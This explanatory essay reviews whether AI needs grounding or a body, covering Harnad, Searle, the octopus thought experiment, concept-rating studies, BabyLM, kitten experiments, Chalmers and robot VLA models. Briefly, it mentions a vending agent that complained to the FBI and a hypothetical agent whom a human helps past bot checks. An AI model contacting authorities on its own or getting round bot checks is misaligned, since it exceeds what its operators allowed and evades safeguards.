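In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the symbol grounding problem. Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, explain it with his comparison to someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The argument runs as follows:

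1. The dictionary explains each Chinese word with other Chinese words.
2. A learner who knows none of them can look up one definition after another without finding out what any word stands for.
3. A program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position.
4. Its symbols therefore have meaning only for the people who use it, just as the words in a book have meaning only for its readers.

The learner could escape by connecting a few words to things they can see or touch. Harnad proposed grounding a system's basic symbols in its ability to recognise things through its senses, and building the other symbols out of those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra looks like a horse with stripes, and then recognise the first zebra they meet. So grounding requires contact with some of the things words describe, but not all of them.

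The argument fits early AI well. Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, could interpret sentences, make plans and carry them out, but Nunes and Antunes point out that its programmers had carefully worked out what its symbols referred to. It is less clear that a language model is like the learner with the dictionary, because the model learns from how people use words in an enormous range of situations, which is much more than a dictionary contains. In *Language writ large*, Harnad still maintains that models such as ChatGPT completely lack grounding in the senses and movement, but he suggests that constraints in human language that show up at a very large scale might explain some of the apparent depth of their answers.

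Harnad built on an argument by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined sitting in a room and following English rules for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. People outside would think someone inside understood Chinese, but Searle would not understand a word. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, which might understand Chinese as a whole even if he doesn't. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument by pointing out that a recipe is only a string of symbols, and symbols are not crumbly, but following a recipe can still produce a crumbly cake.

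Nunes and Antunes think that Searle's argument fails, but they also deny that fluent answers prove understanding. In their view, people can't settle whether a machine understands without a definition of "understand" that includes a test. For survival, a reasonable test is whether a system acts correctly on what it hears. A delivery robot should change its route if someone says "the bridge is out" or "the flood has taken the crossing", but not if it overhears the same words in a bedtime story.

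### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps into the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding patterns. Eventually it can predict how one islander will answer the other, so it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place.

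The octopus can do this without being caught as long as the messages are small talk. Then the remaining islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what the friend thinks. The octopus can reply that it's a great idea, but it can't build the catapult or suggest improvements, because it has never connected the words "rope" or "coconut" to anything. Finally, a bear attacks the islander, who has some sticks and asks how to use them for defence, and the octopus can't help.

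The argument has five steps:

1. The meaning of a message is the connection between its words and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.
2. The octopus receives only the form of the messages, the signals themselves.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to work out that connection.
4. The octopus therefore can't learn what the messages mean, however well it predicts them.
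5. A language model that has learned only by predicting text is in the same position as the octopus.

The premise that form doesn't contain enough information is the most doubtful. People write about the world, so patterns in their writing reflect patterns in the world. For example, travel writing contains much evidence of which cities are close together. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites studies that recovered geographical coordinates, the state of a board game and some of the structure of human colour perception from language models. In the board-game study, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves without showing it the board or telling it the rules. They could read which squares held which pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the network predicted different moves.

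The octopus also has much less to learn from than a language model, because it overhears two people chatting, whereas a model's training text includes advice on surviving bear attacks. Bender and Koller tried the islander's plea for help on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got nothing useful. Current models give sensible advice, and the islander could follow it whether or not the model understood it. This doesn't refute the argument, because the octopus could also cope with messages like those it had seen before, so a danger that nobody had written about would be a better test.

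Developers train many models on images as well as text, and some models learn to program by running their code and finding out whether it works. Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems that learn from form alone, so it does not cover what a model learns from images or from running code.

A model trained only on text might still lack a way to connect what it has learned to its surroundings, much as a hiker can't use an accurate map without working out where they are on it. The model might have learned a great deal about how bears, sticks and trees relate to one another but need a camera to detect that the brown shape ahead is a bear. Whether it also needs a body is a separate question.

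### How closely models' concepts match people's

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests making the dispute more empirical. It argues that a lack of grounding does not by itself rule out language models as models of the mind, and that grounding matters here only if it makes a measurable difference. Researchers have looked for such differences by asking people and models the same questions about words.

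*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people on about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500, with 18 scales in all. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, had no direct connection with the senses or movement. Six measured how much people experience something through a particular sense, such as smell, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body.

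The models got instructions that closely followed those given to people. Xu and colleagues then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which a model did not do detectably worse.

| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini combined |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or motor | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
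| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

GPT-3.5 was trained only on text. GPT-4 was also trained on images, and it improved most on the scales that people associate with vision, which suggests that the images helped. But the two models also differed in other ways, and Gemini did not match people on any sensory scale even though it too was trained on images.

People, too, acquire some knowledge from language alone, as Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) note in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu's study. Most people know what lava is without having felt its heat.

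A model's poor ratings may also be easier to correct than they look. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini extra training on people's sensory and motor ratings. They measured how closely the model's arrangement of words matched people's, in which "pasta" should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses". On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score for English words rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the score for English words, to 0.58.

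The model gained no new senses and was given only numerical ratings from people with bodily experience. This shows that language and ratings can carry a good deal of second-hand information about that experience. However, what the model learned depended heavily on the training task. When Wu and colleagues taught it sensory information through questions and answers instead, its ratings improved much less.

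Chlapanis and colleagues found a different kind of gap in newer models. They asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list four associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might think of a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The team sorted the answers into categories, such as emotions, social matters, and sensations and movements. The models gave more merely verbal associations than people did, and fewer that involved emotions or internal states.

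The team also measured how well each model's mix of categories for each word matched people's. No model's correlation exceeded 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The original words were German and the models received English translations, which might account for some of the gap. But a second experiment with different words gave a similar result: the best model scored 0.33, against about 0.91 for people.

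The models did much better when asked directly how strongly 751 nouns related to things like taste, emotion and movement. The best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. Models seem to have much of this information but not to produce it unprompted the way people do. That could matter for an agent planning a winter journey, which needs to consider numb fingers without being asked. However, the associations a model lists are only weak evidence of how it would plan.

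Agreement with people is also an imperfect standard for judging a machine's concepts. A robot with radar might have a concept of fog that differs from ours and suits the robot better.

### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind provide evidence about how much language can convey about a missing sense. The philosopher John Locke argued that they could learn isolated facts about colours but would not understand colour. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues tested this in 2021 and found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups reasoned similarly about why things have the colours they do. They expected two bananas or two stop signs to match in colour more often than two cars, because a car works equally well in any colour. They also made similar inferences about unfamiliar objects.

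So language can convey an explanatory understanding of something a person can't sense, perhaps even better than it conveys particular facts. This weakens the argument that a system must sense a thing to reason about it. But blind people have other senses, and as Xu and colleagues point out, they can learn by touch some of what others learn by sight. A model that has only received text can't do this.

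The same difficulty affects arguments about Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and became a well-known author. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas cited her in 2021 when arguing that language can compensate for missing senses. Efimov and colleagues reply that her education depended on the senses she still had, particularly touch.

They also describe the Soviet "Zagorsk experiment", in which four deaf-blind students graduated from Moscow State University. Supporters reported that the students had been deaf and blind from birth and at first had no language or conscious thought, but all four had learned to speak before they lost their sight and hearing, and each could still see or hear a little. Their success therefore didn't show that teaching could create a mind from nothing.

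### Learning from as little as a child hears

Meta's Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens, while a 13-year-old may have encountered only about 100 million words, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). Even allowing for tokens being shorter than words, the model had more than 100,000 times as much language to learn from. Trained models can pick up a new word from a sentence or two in the context window, so this comparison makes them look worse than they are. A machine that needed trillions of words about every new situation would survive poorly, because nobody has written that much about an unfamiliar place.

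The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train models on an amount of text closer to the amount of language a child receives. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits the two standard tracks to 10 million and 100 million words and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the results so far. The most common grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, like "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 0.50. The best model scored 0.81 after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million. Individual people score close to 0.90, and their pooled answers reach 0.96.

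Small models did much worse on some rarer constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling can dance" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front, even though "is" comes earlier. Models trained on fewer than 100 million words were hardly better than chance at forming questions like this. Children use adult-like grammar by about five, when they have heard roughly 50 million words.

The models also had some advantages over children. The current rules let them be trained on the same text ten times, so a model with a 100-million-word limit can process a billion words, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Only about 10% of the best model's training text was speech addressed to children. But in one comparison, models learned grammar equally well from 4.3 million words of conversation with children and from the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these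 models probably learn differently from children. They say the results have not refuted Noam Chomsky's theory that children are born with knowledge of grammar, but they don't claim that the results prove it.

Text doesn't include what a child sees while people are talking. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University trained a network on recordings from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1% of the child's waking life. The network learned by matching frames with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. When the researchers gave it a word and four pictures from the recordings, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the pictures instead showed unfamiliar examples of the objects on plain backgrounds, it was right only about 35% of the time.

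The experiment showed that a fairly general learning method could connect some words to things using a small part of one child's experience. It didn't show that the network learned as the child did. People had transcribed the speech for it, and it couldn't choose where to look, pick anything up or ask a question. Bria Long, Michael Frank and colleagues later collected 493 hours of video from a group of children for the first version of the BabyView dataset. Models improved with more of this data but still did worse than models trained on carefully selected data, especially at vision.

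### Language and thought in the brain

Fellous and colleagues caution that language expresses thought but is not the same thing. They cite work by Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who has argued that the two rely on largely separate systems in the brain. Fluent speech and the ability to think usually occur together, so it's easy to treat one as evidence of the other.

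Brain scans provide part of the evidence. Fedorenko's team finds each person's language areas by comparing brain activity when the person reads sentences and when they read strings of nonsense words. These areas respond strongly to sentences but little when the same person does arithmetic or holds numbers in memory. The team has also found that reading computer code depends mainly on areas outside the language system.

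Brain injuries provide stronger evidence that people can do some kinds of reasoning without working language areas. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported on three people with severely impaired grammar who had trouble telling who had done what in sentences such as "The man killed the lion". Yet they could solve subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered, as well as sums with brackets. All three had used language normally before their injuries, so these cases don't show that a child could develop the same abilities without language.

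These findings are mainly a reason not to judge a machine's reasoning by its fluency. A model could write a clear, grammatical plan for crossing a desert but allow for far too little water. Crows also plan without sentences, so there is probably useful knowledge about staying alive that people seldom put into words.

The findings don't rule out reasoning in a model trained on text. They describe how human brains divide language and reasoning between networks, and a different system might use one network for both. Text also records a lot of reasoning, in proofs, repair manuals and arguments, and a model may have to learn some of it to predict the text well. Developers often train models further on mathematics and programming, where a fluent wrong answer gets no reward. Fellous and colleagues accept that such models can do some reasoning but say that small changes to a task can still cause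 them to make mistakes. Their account comes from an August 2025 workshop, so it may not apply equally to later models.

### Having something to say

When a hungry child asks for food, the words express a need and help to meet it. A chatbot can write "I'm hungry", but it doesn't need food. By Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, the chatbot's sentence would mean something only if the chatbot were trying to communicate something with it.

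A robot whose language model could read its battery gauge might tell someone that it had ten minutes of power left. The statement would be true or false, and the robot might stop working if nobody acted on it. Even if a designer had supplied the motive for speaking, the message would help the robot keep running, as a child's request for food helps the child.

Machines that depend on people for power, parts and repairs may benefit more from language than most animals would. Unlike a crow with a broken wing, a robot with a broken gear can ask someone to replace it. Software agents already use language to order stock and hire staff. But an agent that can ask for things may still ask for the wrong ones, as the vending agent did when it complained to the FBI.

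## Whether general intelligence requires a body

Many researchers think that general intelligence requires a body, although language models now write programs and explain the law without one, and the vending agent that complained to the FBI had none either. These researchers and their critics often misunderstand each other because they use "embodiment", the usual word for having a body, in very different ways. Some definitions allow a program with no physical form to count as embodied, while others exclude even a walking robot.

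### What people mean by embodiment

The word has at least four meanings in this debate:

- It can mean a loop of sensing and acting, in which a system's actions change what it senses next. The loop may run entirely inside a simulation.
- It can mean a physical body whose shape does part of the work. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described legs that walk down a gentle slope without a motor or a computer, because their weight and proportions are enough to produce the steps.
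- It can mean a history of bodily experience, such as having touched, carried and dropped things, whether or not the system can still do so.
- It can mean a living body that must maintain itself, so that what happens around it matters to it.

Fellous and colleagues define embodiment mainly by the loop between sensing and acting. An embodied system can be physical, biological or simulated, as long as it is autonomous, takes in signals through sensors and acts on its surroundings. They add that this generally implies a body with physical limits, and that the system keeps an identity over time. *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026) uses the term more broadly. It locates meaning in an agent's relationship with its surroundings more than in its body, and considers ChatGPT as an agent in a social world.

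Other definitions are stricter. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define embodiment as being present in physical space, which excludes simulated animals. *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* requires an embodied system to be close to a living thing, in that it produces itself and depends on its surroundings. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, list embodiment among four things that language models need for human-level intelligence, but they use the word as short for "embodied sentience", the ability to feel sensations and have subjective experiences. In that usage the question becomes whether intelligence requires consciousness, which giving a model a physical body would not answer.

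"Requires" is ambiguous too. A system might need a body to develop intelligence but not to keep it. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, had a stroke in 1995 that left him able to move little more than one eyelid, and he dictated a book by blinking. His case shows that an adult can think well with almost no control over his body, but he had already lived for 43 years in a body that worked, so it doesn't show that a child could learn to think in that condition. A body might also be helpful without being necessary. A child who throws a ball around learns quickly how it bounces, but someone who watched enough videos of balls might learn much the same thing more slowly.

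### The argument from known examples

Fellous and colleagues propose that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They present this as a hypothesis, and their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The only intelligent agents that everyone agrees on, humans and other animals, have bodies.
2. Intelligence includes any adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a complex, changing environment, and not only the use of language.
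3. Evolution connects the complex behaviour of animals such as octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees with the more advanced behaviour of humans.
4. A body is therefore probably necessary for general intelligence.

The agreed examples of general intelligence all have bodies, but they also come from one evolutionary history. They all have cells that use DNA, and the same reasoning would make DNA necessary for intelligence. Testing whether intelligence needs a body would require trying to produce it without one, and evolution never produced an animal without a body. Octopuses and crows evolved large brains separately, which suggests that intelligence can arise more than once, but they are not independent tests of whether it needs a body, because their last common ancestor already had one.

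The argument also depends heavily on the word "agreed" in its first premise. That word excludes language models, the obvious candidates for intelligence without a body, because people disagree about whether they qualify. The argument is circular if critics reject these models for lacking a body. If they reject them for failing at certain tasks, the failures are the real evidence, and someone still has to show that a body would fix them.

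The second premise suits the question of survival well, since it counts a crow's foraging as intelligence. But a program that never reproduces would not meet it however well it reasoned, so adopting it largely decides the answer in advance. Fellous and colleagues also suggest that embodiment may be the key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already show, to the "actual" kind. An experiment could test this if the "actual" kind could do something the "simulated" kind could not, but otherwise it is hard to see how.

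Their hypothesis is also weaker than it sounds, because their definition allows simulated systems. A virtual animal in a virtual forest could satisfy the definition, so no robot is required.

### What evolution took longest to produce

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 1991 that researchers should start with perception and movement, citing the timing of evolution. Single-celled life appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago, and humans in roughly their present form appeared about 2.5 million years ago. If the history of life were a single day, humans would arrive about a minute before midnight, and writing would take up the last eighth of a second. According to a course sheet from MIT OpenCourseWare, Brooks concluded that language and problem solving must be easy compared with moving around and surviving.

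One robot that Brooks built had a layer of control that kept it from hitting things, another that made it wander, and a third that sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensing fairly directly to action, so the robot did not need a central map or a plan. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review named after his paper, quotes a passage in which Brooks accepted that such simple behaviours might not always combine into something useful. He thought careful design could often make them do so.

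The timing is weak evidence about difficulty. Evolution has no goals, so the three billion years before language appeared don't measure how hard it was to produce. Language also appeared very late and apparently in only one surviving lineage, which could equally mean that it is hard to evolve. Engineers also work differently from evolution. They made wheeled vehicles long before walking ones, although animals evolved legs and never wheels on axles.

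Brooks was arguably right that language would be easier for machines than moving around, as Moravec's paradox would also suggest. But he expected language to be fairly simple once a system could already perceive and act, whereas language models became fluent without doing much of either. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) observes that a system which learns concepts from language before it controls a body reverses the human order of development. Learning in this order might leave gaps in what the system knows, but that doesn't show that the human order is the only one that works.

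Brooks also distrusted simulated worlds because he thought their builders' intuitions about what to include would mislead them. For example, they might give a simulated corridor walls and doors but leave out the loose carpet that jams a real robot's wheel. Marvin Minsky, by contrast, thought building real robots wasted time because researchers could learn most of the same lessons in simulation. Cully's damaged robot needed only a few real trials on top of its simulated ones, which suggests that simulation can supply much of the experience a robot needs.

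### Common sense and the kitten experiment

Melanie Mitchell claims in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that common sense needs substantial interaction with the world, a view of hers that Millhouse and colleagues summarized. She traces the opposite belief partly to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who proposed in the 1970s that a system for manipulating symbols has everything it needs for general intelligence. Later researchers replaced the symbols with neural networks, but in her view most of them continued to ignore the body.

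She cites evidence that the parts of the brain that handle thinking are richly connected to those that handle sensing and movement, and that people understand many abstract ideas through bodily ones. English speakers, for example, "grasp" a point and say that prices "rise". She compares the neural networks of 2021 to a brain in a vat, which takes in data and gives out instructions without active contact with the world.

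The evidence that human concepts grow out of sensing and moving seems fairly strong. *What General Intelligence Requires* accepts this, but judges that the further claim, that no bodiless system could be generally intelligent, "goes beyond the available evidence". We can't infer how a machine must come to understand prices from how people did. Mitchell's comparison with a brain in a vat also fits less well now, because a software agent that runs its own code, reads the error message and tries again is acting on its surroundings, even though it has no body.

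In the best-known experiment on learning through action, published in 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and put each pair in a lit carousel for a few hours a day. One kitten could walk around, and its movements pulled the other along in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

Held and Hein then tested whether each kitten put out its paws when lowered towards a surface, avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff" (a sheet of glass over a drop), and blinked when an object came towards it. The active kittens behaved normally, while the passive ones failed. Seeing the world move was apparently not enough for a kitten to learn to guide its own movements by sight.

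But the passive kittens had bodies too. They could move their legs in the basket and walk about in the dark between sessions, but they had no chance to connect their own walking with changes in what they saw. The experiment is therefore evidence that a loop of sensing and acting matters, but not that the loop has to be physical. A kitten in a good enough simulation might have learned the same connection.

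The harm also didn't last. After two days of moving freely in the light, the passive kittens passed the tests of paw placement and depth perception that they had failed earlier. Passive experience may therefore have left them needing only a little practice. The experiment tested how kittens use sight to guide movement, and none of its tests required them to solve a problem or cope with an unfamiliar situation, so the results provide little evidence about general intelligence.

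Hein's later work suggests how specific these connections are. He proposed that kittens learn in stages. First, eye movements come to guide turns of the head, which prepares the kitten to learn about the space around it by walking. It must learn about that space before it can learn to reach for things accurately by watching its own limbs move. If this is right, an animal learns many separate things through its body, and a machine might need only some of them.

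### People who grew up without typical movement

People whose bodies have never worked in the usual way provide better evidence about thinking. Spinal muscular atrophy is a genetic disease that weakens the muscles, often from infancy, and many children who have it never walk. In 2002 Alexander von Gontard and colleagues gave intelligence tests to 96 children and adolescents with the disease. Their average score was in the normal range and no lower than that of healthy children. The evidence is limited because the group included milder cases and the disease doesn't damage sight, hearing or touch, but it counts against the idea that normal reasoning depends on a childhood of crawling, climbing and running.

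In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested a more specific theory, that people understand someone else's movement by unconsciously rehearsing it themselves. If the theory is right, people who have never had arms should have trouble understanding what others do with theirs. In eight experiments, people born with missing or very short arms could recognise, anticipate and remember arm and hand actions as well as other people could, despite some variation between individuals.

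These participants all had living bodies to maintain and a great deal of bodily experience. A child who cannot walk can still turn to look at a face, cry to bring someone over and feel what that person does, so the child's actions still affect what the child senses. The studies show that people can develop normal intelligence without a typical range of movement, but not what would happen to someone with no bodily experience.

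Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, knows of no human who has lacked every sense, including the bodily ones, since birth. He thinks such a person would very likely never learn to think. This is a large concession from a philosopher who argues that thinking without senses is possible, but it concerns human biology, and he does not think it applies to every possible mind.

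### Whether a thinker needs senses

Chalmers asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never sensed anything and has no mental images. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man whom God creates fully formed, floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that he can't feel them. Avicenna thought the man would still know that he existed. Chalmers notes that the floating man has senses but isn't using them, so he is not quite a pure thinker.

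Chalmers's own example is a computer system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He argues from this example as follows:

1. We can conceive of such a system without any apparent contradiction.
2. If we can conceive of something, it is possible unless we find a specific reason why it isn't.
3. Nobody has found a convincing reason of that kind.
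4. A pure thinker is therefore possible, and thinking does not require sensing.

The premise that needs the most defense is that nobody has found a convincing reason why general intelligence would require a body. Some psychologists hold that all human concepts are partly sensory, and some philosophers hold that all thinking involves the body. Chalmers replies that the evidence supports only the weaker claims that *some* concepts are sensory and *some* thinking involves the body. It is plausible that nobody could fully understand "red" without having seen it, but much less plausible that understanding "two" depends on any particular sense. Even if every human concept were sensory, a machine's concepts might not be.

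The second premise is open to doubt, because people can conceive of impossible things when they don't know enough. Someone who knew no chemistry could imagine water that contained no hydrogen. Chalmers allows that we might be similarly ignorant of the nature of thinking, and that thinking might turn out to involve the senses.

His pure thinker could think about numbers, logic, causes and its own existence, and speculate that something outside was causing its thoughts. But it would miss a great deal. It couldn't fully understand pain or loudness, know how to ride a bicycle, or think of a particular object as "that one". If it could exchange messages in words, it could learn about Barack Obama or water from other people, much as we learn about historical figures we never met.

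Even if a pure thinker is possible, it would have no general intelligence by Legg and Hutter's definition, because without inputs or outputs it couldn't do anything. It couldn't notice its power supply failing or tell anyone. Chalmers's argument is about thought, and a system could have a wide range of thoughts without being able to survive.

### How much text-trained models can do

The performance of language models is more direct evidence than an imagined being. Chalmers reports that OpenAI tested versions of GPT-4 with and without image input on law exams and similar tests, and that they usually did about equally well. He predicts that adding images should not improve a powerful model's performance on text tasks if both versions receive the same information. He also cites studies in which models trained on text arranged colours and spatial directions in nearly the same way as models trained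 on images. By his account, a text model needed only brief further training to apply what it had learned to controlling a body. This is a little like the passive kittens, which caught up after two days.

Later text models went much further in some subjects. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took in only text, and the company reported that it solved about 80% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition for schools. So a system can solve difficult problems without a body or images. But R1 learned partly by attempting problems and receiving rewards for correct answers, which is a simple form of acting and getting a response. Its results therefore don't show that a system can develop this skill without feedback.

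Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject for a model without a body, because everything relevant can be written down. We can't infer from R1's performance whether a model could learn from text to judge how much weight a wet branch will bear. Xu and colleagues also found that language models agreed with people less about the features of words related to the senses and movement than about other features. A body may be more useful for some subjects than for others.

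Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence needs grounding but not a body. In their view, an intelligent agent has to have goals, predict what will happen, understand cause and effect, and learn from experience, and a program could do all of this in a digital environment. Goals require a way to tell better states from worse ones, and a program can get that from feedback. Understanding causes requires acting and seeing the result, which a program can do with files and websites.

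They imagine a language model on a server that can read and write files, run code and use the internet. Someone asks it to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. It finds programming jobs, sells small pieces of software, compares what each activity earns and does more of what pays best. A cooperative human transfers money and gets it past checks for bots, but supplies no ideas. The example is convincing within its limits, because the task doesn't require the agent to be in any particular place.

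Ma and Narayanan treat survival as just one difficult, long-term goal in a complicated environment, and argue that other sufficiently complicated goals would also require intelligence. But their imagined agent doesn't have to work to survive, because they assume that energy and computing are so abundant that running it costs essentially nothing. Andon Market's computing bill, by contrast, was more than 90% of its sales. They also argue that a computer's physical form doesn't matter, because another machine can carry out the same computation. That is true of the computation, but it wouldn't help an agent whose only server had flooded.

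They concede that a body might be the only practical way to learn physical intuition, such as how objects fall or balance, although they think images and sound could teach this in theory. They also expect AI to arise first in systems with bodies, because a rich and consistent digital world is difficult to build. Their position is therefore compatible with a robot being the quickest route to general intelligence.

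### Having a body without being embodied

Beaulieu and Kriegman argue in *Glamour muscles* (2023) that most robots aren't embodied in the way that matters. They see choosing which way to move as no different in principle from choosing which word to write. A robot may learn more efficiently because it collects its own data as it moves around, but a program with enough suitable data could learn the same causes and effects. A robot's designers have also decided in advance what it can sense and do, so a robot with light sensors will never turn them into smoke detectors, however useful that would be.

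Beaulieu and Kriegman define being embodied as taking part in building, changing and preserving one's own body. They call ordinary robots "glamour muscles" because these copy the look of living things but depend on people for upkeep. A phone can beep more urgently as its battery runs down, but it loses nothing when the battery dies. They say that being fragile, as a soufflé is, isn't enough either. They conclude that a computer program that can't move through space might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks.

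For example, in the 1950s the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal threads in a chemical solution by passing electricity through it. He supplied energy for growth to the parts whose output showed a response to sound, and the threads became sensitive to vibration. Pask had chosen what the system would sense, but the structure that sensed it came from the material rather than from anyone's design.

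This standard may be too high even for animals. A crow won't grow a new sense organ during its life, even if it needs one. Crows could evolve one only over many generations. Beaulieu and Kriegman could reply that a crow builds itself from an egg and that its muscles and brain keep changing with use. That is a real difference from most robots, but one of degree, since Wyder's robots had a little of this ability and could replace a dead part with a fresh one. Beaulieu and Kriegman's argument is also more about what makes living things adaptable than about what it takes to solve problems, since a chess program can play superbly without helping to maintain itself.

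*What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* warns that making a machine depend on its surroundings as an organism does may not be feasible, and that if it is, people may not be able to control the result.

### Disagreements about facts and about the word

The answer for a given system depends on which of the four meanings is used. The brain in a vat in this table came from an adult, and a computer sends it signals that change in response to the brain's signals.

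| System | Loop of sensing and acting | Physical shape does part of the work | History of bodily experience | Living body that maintains itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Walking robot | Yes | Yes | If it learned by moving | No |
| Brain in a vat | Yes | No | Yes | Partly, since its cells live but pumps supply them |
| Simulated animal | Yes | Only in the simulation | Only in the simulation | No |
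| Software agent with a file system | Yes | No | No, only other people's accounts | No |

If someone replaced the computer's signals with a recording, the brain's actions would no longer affect what it sensed, but it would keep its memories of having a body. It might go on thinking for some time, as Bauby did. A brain grown in the vat would have no such memories, and whether it could learn to think would depend on how good its simulated world was. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers similarly proposes building models that perceive, speak and act in rich virtual worlds.

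Fellous and colleagues would call the simulated animal embodied. Ma and Narayanan would say that it isn't, because it has no presence in physical space. But both groups could agree about everything the animal senses, does and learns, so they disagree here only about the word "embodied". Much of their larger disagreement is also about the word. Fellous and colleagues say that intelligence requires embodiment and Ma and Narayanan deny it, yet both groups think an agent must act on its surroundings and learn from what happens.

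People could also settle part of the dispute by deciding what "intelligence" should cover. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) recommends a notion broad enough for agents with different bodies or none, while accepting that no one can understand human intelligence without considering the human body. This seems sensible, because if "general intelligence" meant intelligence like a person's, it would be almost trivially true that a machine needed something like a person's body to have it.

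Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the words the same way. Ma and Narayanan think a system has to act to understand cause and effect, while Beaulieu and Kriegman think enough recorded data would be enough. Someone who only watches a street will see umbrellas and puddles together and may not be able to tell whether umbrellas cause puddles, but opening an umbrella on a dry day would show that they don't. Records of other people's experiments might supply the same information. Researchers could test this by letting one model act in an unfamiliar simulated world, giving another only the recordings, and then changing how the world works to compare how well they adapt.

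Whether a system can learn things from a physical body that it can't learn from a simulation is also a question of fact, and so is whether having to maintain itself makes a system more adaptable. To test the second, researchers could train two robots with the same body and controller. One would have to find its own power and deal with its own faults, while technicians looked after the other. If the first then coped better with problems new to both, this would be good evidence that having to maintain itself helps a system develop intelligence. If the two did equally well, Beaulieu and Kriegman could still say that only the first was embodied, but that difference would not have made it more capable.

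## How general models perform in robot bodies

Engineers now run robots on models first trained on text and images, so some questions about what a body adds are now practical. A good test is whether such a robot can work in a house it has never entered, because a machine that works only where it was trained would not last long elsewhere.

### From a camera image to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and an instruction and produces motor commands. Developers usually start from a network that has already learned from pictures and text, then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. One widely used VLA is π0.5, which the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, describe a version of it for a simulated robot with wheels and two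 arms. To clear a table, a robot like this repeats a short loop:

1. Cameras on its head and both wrists each take a picture, and its joints report their positions.
2. The pretrained part of the network processes the pictures together with the task.
3. A smaller part, the action expert, produces the next 30 commands, which cover one second. Each command is a set of 21 numbers for the wheels, torso, arms and grippers.
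4. The robot carries out some or all of those commands, then takes new pictures.

In the first few rounds, the robot moves its hand towards a plate. In later rounds, it closes the gripper, lifts the plate and carries it to the sink. It can do this without a written plan because the new pictures show a slightly emptier table each time.

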